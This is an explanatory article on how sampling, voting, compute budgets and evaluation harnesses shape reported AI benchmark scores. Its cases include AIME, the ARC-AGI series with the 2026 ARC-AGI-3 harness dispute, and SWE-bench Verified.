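OpenAI's o1 announcement is a better precedent for xAI. OpenAI opened it by claiming that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME. On the 2024 contest, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 with one sample per problem and 12.5 with a vote among 64. OpenAI based the top-500 claim on a score of 13.9, for which it generated 1,000 samples per problem, about 16 times as many as xAI used for Grok 3's headline score, and chose among them with a trained scoring model. OpenAI disclosed this further down the page, and it gave both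 single-attempt and voting scores for GPT-4o, the comparison model.

The o1 results also show that the benefit of voting depends on the test. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score on AIME 2024 from 74.4% to 83.3%, but on GPQA Diamond only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology part. One likely reason is that wrong answers scatter more on the AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on a multiple-choice test with a few options. A developer that reports voting scores only where voting helps can make a model look better than it would across all tests.

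### The case for voting

Majority voting works without an answer key, so a customer with a hard mathematics problem can pay for 64 answers and take the most common one. A score obtained this way describes something the model can do, at a higher price. In *Gemini 1.0*, his post on the Gemini launch, Mowshowitz wanted Google to offer sampling and voting as a paid setting in its chatbot. Developers later sold extra compute of a related kind. In 2025, according to Scientific American, xAI charged $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 for a package including a version that ran multiple agents.

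Both launches unfairly compared a model that had many attempts with a rival that had one. Giving both models the same number of samples would have been fairer, but it would not have fully equalised the compute, because one model may reason for much longer per attempt. According to LatestLY, a commentator known as Teortaxes, whose own version of the AIME chart circulated during the dispute, thought Grok looked good in it and wanted more scrutiny of the compute behind o3-mini's supposedly single attempt. Comparing the models at equal cost would address both objections, but the result might then depend on the budget, since a model that is cheaper to run could be sampled more times within it.

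### Later reporting and saturation

Two months after the Grok dispute, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported single-attempt and voting scores separately. With access to a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 100% with a vote among eight attempts. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models without tools. MathArena had meanwhile continued to average the scores of single attempts, without voting, and listed what each model cost to run.

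Later models left little room for voting to improve scores on either test. In September 2024, nine months after Gemini Ultra reached 90% on MMLU with 32 samples, o1-preview scored 92.3% with one attempt, although it also wrote long reasoning before each answer. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues later measured 95.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on single attempts without tools, more than Grok 3 had scored with 64. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 90.8%, and a single run through a contest of this kind cost 18 cents on average. Both models came out after the problems were public, so training on them may have raised the scores. By May 2026, the best score Epoch AI listed on a similar set of mock AIME problems was 100%.

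## OpenAI's o3 and the cost of points on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

xAI sampled 64 answers per problem for Grok 3's headline score. Two months earlier, OpenAI had sampled 1,024 per puzzle for a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a test on which language models had done badly until then. That run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, and the organisers now publish the cost of an entry beside its score.

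### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and none requires more than basic notions such as objects and counting, which children acquire very early.

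The answer has to match the correct grid exactly, but the solver gets two guesses and only one has to be right. The second guess is useful when the examples fit more than one rule. If the shape that turns red is both the largest and the leftmost in every example, a solver can submit one answer for each rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark and keeps some of the tasks unpublished. It never sends the private set to outside companies, but it tests commercial models on the semi-private set through their interfaces, so those tasks could leak. The semi-private set has 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025.

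### Thousands of programs per puzzle

GPT-4o, answering normally, solved 5% of the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), showed that the same model could do far better with heavy sampling. His method works like this:

1. GPT-4o sees the puzzle as an image and as text, reasons about the rule, and writes a Python program that carries it out. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
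2. A computer runs every program on the example grids and compares the output with the right answers, which are part of the puzzle.
3. If few programs pass, GPT-4o looks at what the 12 most promising failures produced and tries to repair them. This adds about 3,000 programs.
4. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the answer for the new grid, and the system submits the most common answers.

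The examples make it possible to select programs without an answer key, which was not possible for the mathematics problems in *Large Language Monkeys*. But a program can fit three examples and still have the wrong rule, so the last step is a vote.

Greenblatt's system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public tasks with three guesses per task, and 48% with two. Before the repair step, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. The engineering, which took him about six days, raised the score more than the sampling did. He estimated that with his first prompt and no repair step, he would have needed about 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, more than 180 times as many as he used.

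Greenblatt called the 50% a record because the previous best was 34%. Readers pointed out that the 34% came from the private set, and that the same earlier system had scored a little over 50% on the public set. Greenblatt agreed, and wrote that he would not have claimed a record had he known. The earlier system may have been overfitted to the public tasks, so the comparison didn't settle which method was better, but it did show that a public ARC-AGI score is a poor predictor of a private one.

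In September 2024, ARC Prize reported that a smaller version of the method, with 2,048 programs per task, scored 43%. It had also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored only 18% on the semi-private set and took 70 hours to run the 400 public tasks, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. ARC Prize argued that once developers can vary the compute, "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score". It added that a simple search without AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI, although beating the benchmark that way would take more than 100 million programs per task.

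### The o3 preview

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, on the last of 12 days of product announcements. The foundation had tested a preview of the model at two levels of compute, which OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on the semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
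| Score on the public set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens used on the semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per semi-private task | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The smaller run stayed within the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard and took first place. The larger one used about 172 times the compute and did not qualify.

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample on the semi-private set, so the larger run's extra 12 points came from drawing more samples and choosing among them, not from longer thinking. That is about 1.6 points per doubling, roughly half of what Greenblatt got, although o3 started much closer to 100%. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system chose. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought with a second model judging them. If so, the judge could make errors that running a Python program on the examples would avoid.

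The larger run also took o3 past 85%, the score required for ARC Prize's Grand Prize, but the prize was reserved for efficient, open-source systems, so o3 did not qualify. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, says o3 had passed the nominal human baseline for the first time. On 100 tasks, a score of 87.5% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the 2.5-point margin over 85% could be due to chance.

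OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that systems can learn the format from them, so this was not cheating. A commenter on Greenblatt's post wrote that GPT-4o had also trained on the public tasks, so earlier models may have had similar help. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so it is unknown how much that training contributed to the score.

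### Three prices for one run

The estimated cost of the o3 runs has changed twice since December 2024, although nobody repeated the runs. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price per token.

The first version of the announcement gave a cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public tasks and no figure for the larger one. The blogger Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied that cost by 172 to estimate the larger run at about $1.1 million. The token counts for the public set imply about half that. At the same price per token, the semi-private set would have cost about $20 per task for the smaller run and $3,400 for the larger.

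In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, which was about ten times higher than the price it had used before. *ARC-AGI-2* therefore lists $200 per task for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger one. *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a news report published by BusinessGhana, gives a possible figure of $30,000 per task for the larger run. At $200 per task, the smaller run would have cost $20,000 in total, twice the limit it had qualified under.

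In December 2025 ARC Prize repriced the runs again, using the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The semi-private runs now come to $26 and $4,560 per task, or $456,000 in total for the larger one. These figures use retail prices, and OpenAI's own computing costs may have been quite different. The token counts are more reliable for comparisons over time because they have not changed.

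### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released model could also read images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less compute available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although its training data probably included some of them from the web.

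OpenAI's o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored under 3% at both settings. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that figure off the leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first were the easier ones. If the missing answers had been counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

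So a customer who had read about the 87.5% score in December could buy a model that scored 53% in April. OpenAI disclosed the change, but in December it had announced the preview and the product under the same name.

### Cost limits and a separate contest

After the o3 test, ARC Prize made cost a required part of every result it reports. Its leaderboard plots score against cost per task. A line connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning, and it usually flattens at higher levels. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the two older tests, the chart shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

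A developer can still spend a lot within that limit, so the foundation also runs an annual Kaggle contest that allows much less compute. The 2025 rules (ARC Prize, 2025) gave each entry about $50 of computing, double the 2024 amount. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out models such as GPT and Claude. Any team that reached 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 at roughly $2.50 per task would win a $700,000 Grand Prize.

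The contest also limited what teams could learn from their scores. As in the Netflix Prize, the public standings used one hidden set and the prizes depended on another. ARC Prize scored entries on that private set only once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their code before seeing the result.

In late 2025 ARC Prize started a programme to certify scores on its hidden tasks, with a panel of academics to audit the process. It said companies were eager to announce ARC-AGI scores at product launches and some start-ups used them to raise money, but self-reported scores were often based on different tasks and prompts. In the same announcement, it named five AI labs as new sponsors. The foundation says donations don't affect testing, and the panel gives outsiders some way to check this.

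### Scores and costs in 2025

The best results of late 2025 show how much the price of a score had changed, and how much it still varied between systems:

| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
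| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, but none came near the Grand Prize. The winning team, NVARC, used test-time training, in which a system keeps training its network on each new puzzle's examples before answering. NVARC's cost of $0.20 per task is about $50 divided by the 240 semi-private and private tasks.

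NVARC received $25,000 for the top score. The first prize for a paper, which can reward a new idea even if it doesn't get the top score, was $50,000. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won it for a network with only 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Commercial models scored higher and cost more. When ARC Prize (2025) reviewed the year on 5 December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model it had verified. The company Poetiq had the top score, using a harness it had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness runs a refinement loop in which the model proposes a solution, the software checks it against the examples, and the model uses the result to improve its next attempt. Greenblatt's repair step was a single round of the same process.

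Poetiq's harness raised Gemini's score by 23 points and its cost about 38-fold. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. ARC Prize created a separate leaderboard category, Model Refinements, to track what such harnesses add to commercial models.

A few days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the Pro version scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, matching Poetiq's system without an outside harness. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 17.6%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq then applied its method to GPT-5.2 and announced a score of 75% on the public tasks for under $8 per task. That was above the human average of 60%, but Poetiq reported the score itself, and anyone could have studied the tasks beforehand.

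One observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues also describe the refinement harnesses they had seen as specific to one domain, but they expect commercial models to incorporate more general versions, which would make the outside harness unnecessary. The method still needs something to check answers against, and most jobs do not come with worked examples as every ARC-AGI question does.

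Longer reasoning was often wasted. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

### What the expensive run showed

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that contests should allow more compute, because costly successes give advance warning. He wrote that if a system can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, the task will probably cost far less within a few years.

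The o3 preview supports this argument. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At the current estimate, the larger o3 run cost about 900 times as much per task, so it made sense only as a demonstration. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3 for a little over twice what people had been paid.

ARC Prize called this a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year, in a post that Willison quoted, and OpenAI used the same number in its launch announcement. The number depends heavily on the price chosen for o3, which ARC Prize had changed only the day before. The factor would have been about 260 with the original estimate of about $3,000 per task, and about 2,600 with the $30,000 estimate from the spring.

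Some of the fall in the price of an ARC-AGI-1 point may have come from models' familiarity with the test rather than from cheaper reasoning on unfamiliar problems. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model referred to colours in its reasoning and matched them correctly to the numbers in the grid, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that such data was helping models solve both versions of the test. It could not tell how much the data helped, or whether developers had included it on purpose.

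The smaller o3 run was arguably stronger evidence of progress than the larger one. With six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, while GPT-4o had reached 43% with 2,048 programs. The comparison is not clean, because o3's samples were long and the two models may have had different amounts of practice on the public tasks. But it fits Chollet's view that GPT-4 could not have achieved such a result with any amount of extra compute. The larger run raised o3's score above 85%.

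When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, the smaller configuration of the o3 preview scored about 4% at an estimated $200 per task, while a panel of people could solve every task for about $17 per task, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 54% within nine months, so o3's low score was a poor guide to how long the new test would last.

By November 2026, the best models had little left to gain on either benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The gap between first and second place is two of the 120 tasks. All three models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

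Small systems without access to those models caught up almost as fast. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) again barred internet access and required open-source code. It also said this would be the test's last year as a Kaggle contest. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier, and took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize had written that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on these puzzles, but that solving them efficiently still required new science.

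## The 2026 dispute over test setups on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, in March 2026. It had given harnesses such as Poetiq's a separate category on ARC-AGI-2, but it kept them off the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard so that scores would reflect the model alone. However, some software always has to connect a model to a game. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one peaking at 62.7% and the other at 99.9%. The two setups differed mainly in how the software handled the model's memory.

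### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of at most five keys, undoes the last move, or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, while later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

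ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them finished. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games.

The score measures how few actions a system needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who finished it, ranks them by number of actions, and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

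level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. A system that finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game, using as many actions as the baseline, gets 6/21 of the points, or 29%. If it uses twice as many actions on each level, it gets 7%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

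Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and tool calls cost money but don't lower the score. A system that rebuilds a game in code can therefore try thousands of moves in its own copy and then play only the best ones.

### The launch rule

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would still be visible on the next turn.

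The launch paper gives two reasons for excluding custom harnesses. First, developers can build one with knowledge of the public games, which makes a score on those games meaningless. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Second, developers can fill a harness with strategies for this kind of game, or train a model on thousands of imitations, so the score would partly measure the developers' intelligence. Anyone could still post results from a custom harness on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default.

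ARC Prize had evidence that such harnesses help in some games but not others. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

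The launch paper concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to others. These two results are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because TR87 was not one of the three target games either. They show that the Duke harness helped enormously in one game and not at all in another. The paper also took the 97.1% score as proof that ARC Prize's method of connecting models to the games was not holding the models back. OpenAI challenged that conclusion four months later.

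The paper, which lists François Chollet as the benchmark's designer, accepts some software around a model. It distinguishes strategies that people wrote for these games from ideas general enough to help with any task. It predicts that developers will build the general ideas into their own products, as OpenAI did when it built chain-of-thought reasoning into o1 after outsiders had first added it to GPT-3 through prompts. The official test therefore treats everything behind a company's general-purpose programming interface (API) as part of the model, including any tools that ARC Prize can't see.

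### From 0.5% to 30%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize changed the official set-up slightly when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited the model to write notes for its later turns. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000, so even the official scores from the first months come from two different prompts.

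OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on 9 July. Claude Opus 5 took the lead on 24 July with 30.16%, although there was only time to test it at high reasoning effort, not the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Excluding harnesses could not rule out special training. The Decoder compared Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 with its much smaller gain on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

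### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the lead, OpenAI published an experiment of its own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so why did it score 7.8% on simple 2D games? When OpenAI's staff looked at the model's attempts, they found that it spent a long time on every move and made little progress. They blamed two features of ARC Prize's software:

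1. **Discarded reasoning.** Sol reasons privately before each move. The software kept a record of its moves and short visible notes but deleted the reasoning behind them, so on every turn the model had to work out the game again.
2. **Rolling truncation.** When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the public game vc33. A model as quick as a person would have lost its first moves before it finished the level.

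OpenAI changed the setup to use retained reasoning and compaction. With retained reasoning, the model still has access to its earlier private reasoning on later turns. With compaction, the API replaces old material with a summary when the conversation gets too long, so that the model keeps what it has learned about the game. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

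Neither setting is specific to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and had trained the model to work with access to its past reasoning. Under the launch paper's distinction, both settings count as general ideas, although ARC Prize's software did not use them.

The Decoder's headline on the experiment was about OpenAI claiming to beat Opus 5, but the scores do not support that comparison. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's settings. The public games were apparently easier for Sol, which had scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games in the same official setup. Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is much better evidence of the settings' effect, because the model and games were the same.

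OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The average is this low because many people did not finish every level, and because squaring the ratio further lowers the score of anyone slower than the baseline. By this estimate, Sol's score rose from about a quarter of the average person's to about four fifths.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older API that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the common setup had put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. But OpenAI still offered the older API, which it calls its legacy Chat Completions API, though it recommended that developers switch to the newer one.

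### Harnesses built for the games

Outside teams changed much more than two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presented Schema, a harness in which the model writes a program that reproduces the rules of the game. The harness checks the program's predictions against what happened in the game, has the model correct the program, and uses it to plan moves. This takes full advantage of the rule that only moves in the real game count.

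Schema reached 98.98% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each score, the team reran games that scored below 80 on the first run, using a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. ARC Prize's official test allows a model only one run.

Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 and compared this with the model's official score of 30.16%. Nvidia researchers reached 100% with the same model and a harness that managed its memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Outside teams have no access to the semi-private games, so both results almost certainly come from the public set, while the official score does not. Some of the 70-point gap may therefore be due to the different games,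 and some to what the builders knew about the public ones.

Contest entries give a better idea of what purpose-built systems can do on games their makers have not seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. But entries again had to run offline, without models such as Opus 5, so the result is weak evidence of how Schema or Strands would do on hidden games.

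### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. This time ARC Prize tested the model in two set-ups, both on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were the two settings from OpenAI's July experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort:

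| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

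Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, so more reasoning did not make up for the memory lost on the Standard harness.

The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved on both harnesses, and on these the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to use tokens to reach them again. Failed attempts are also expensive, because ARC Prize lets a model take up to five times as many actions as the human baseline before it ends the attempt. A model that never works out a level can use all of them, and each action requires another request to the model. The cost of these extra actions probably also explains why the runs at maximum effort were the cheapest in both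 columns, the reverse of the usual pattern, since Astra did more reasoning per move but needed fewer moves.

With reasoning turned off, there should have been no private thoughts to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, presumably caused most of that gain. The lack of private thoughts may also explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. A model that can't think privately has to do its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

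The 99.9% is the best of six scores, each from a single run. The lowest is 96.7%, and maximum effort came second, so there is no reason to think high effort is the best setting. But even the lowest adapter score is far above any score on the Standard harness, so picking the best one hardly affects the comparison.

The twelve runs would have cost about $358,500 at list prices, roughly nine times the amount ARC Prize had declined a few months earlier to spend on retesting six models. Each run also exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still sets for a semi-private run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

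Astra was expensive to run, but at maximum effort on the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to separate people from AI for longer, because it thought a model might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person.

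### A comparison across harnesses

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News coverage compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and presented the difference as two months of progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness, and acknowledged that its own launch story had made the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses.

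On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. There is no semi-private score for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, but its 38.3% on the public games suggests that much of the remaining difference came from the settings. Astra was still a big step forward, gaining 55 points in the set-up that OpenAI had complained about.

ARC Prize promised to label the harness for each result from then on. Its leaderboard distinguishes the two, but its separate table of results gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, so readers can easily make the comparison that TNW had to correct.

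### What each harness measures

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to win these games using only its own notes. Outsiders can read those notes to see what the model has understood, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

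Identical conditions do not affect all models equally, though. A model trained to rely on its past private reasoning loses more when the software deletes that reasoning than a model that habitually writes everything down. The conditions also differ from those of the human testers, who had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A low score on the Standard harness can mean that a model is bad at learning new games, or only that it is bad at leaving itself notes. The adapter results show that Astra's low score came mostly from poor note-taking.

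OpenAI defends its settings by arguing that customers use them. The adapter score is the relevant one for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game over hundreds of moves, since developers can switch on the same features for other work. This argument would be much weaker for a harness like Schema, whose designers built its method around these games. It is also weaker for comparing companies, because each company's adapter combines its model with its own memory software, and a higher score could come from either.

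ARC Prize's testing partner PRO-LONG went further with a harness that let Astra write and run code. The model built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools because the human testers could not run code.

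### The November scores

By November, the choice of harness decided which company was in first place. Faisal and ARC Prize's table of results give these scores for the leading models of the autumn:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, but on the Standard harness it scored 11 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given Fable's Standard score as 79%, which would make the gap 9 points. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable's 97.72%, but that result is so far above Fable's Standard score that it must have come from the adapter.

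The adapter scores barely distinguish the three models. Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon differ by about a quarter of a point, after one run each on 55 games. On the Standard harness, they are 31 points apart. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by almost 8 points on that harness, compared with a tenth of a point on the adapter. The older Standard harness is therefore still useful for ranking models, although its rankings partly reflect how well models perform without the memory features their developers normally provide.

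Faisal reports that ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new benchmark is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas, which neither ARC-AGI-3 harness was designed to measure.

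## Parallel attempts and tuned harnesses on coding leaderboards

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness decided which company came first. Harness choice can also affect rankings on coding leaderboards, where developers can gain more points by having a model attempt each task several times and submitting the most promising attempt. From August 2024 until early 2026, much of the competition centred on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose scores companies routinely quoted when they launched a model.

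### Hidden tests and visible tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each one starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that human programmers have already resolved. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a code change, or patch. The patch must then pass two sets of hidden tests:

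1. Tests that fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue correctly.
2. Regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show whether the patch has broken anything else.

SWE-bench came out in 2023. For the Verified version, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded.

An agent works on these tasks much as a programmer would. It searches the code, writes a script that reproduces the bug, edits the files and runs the script again. Anthropic has described attempts that took more than 100 steps.

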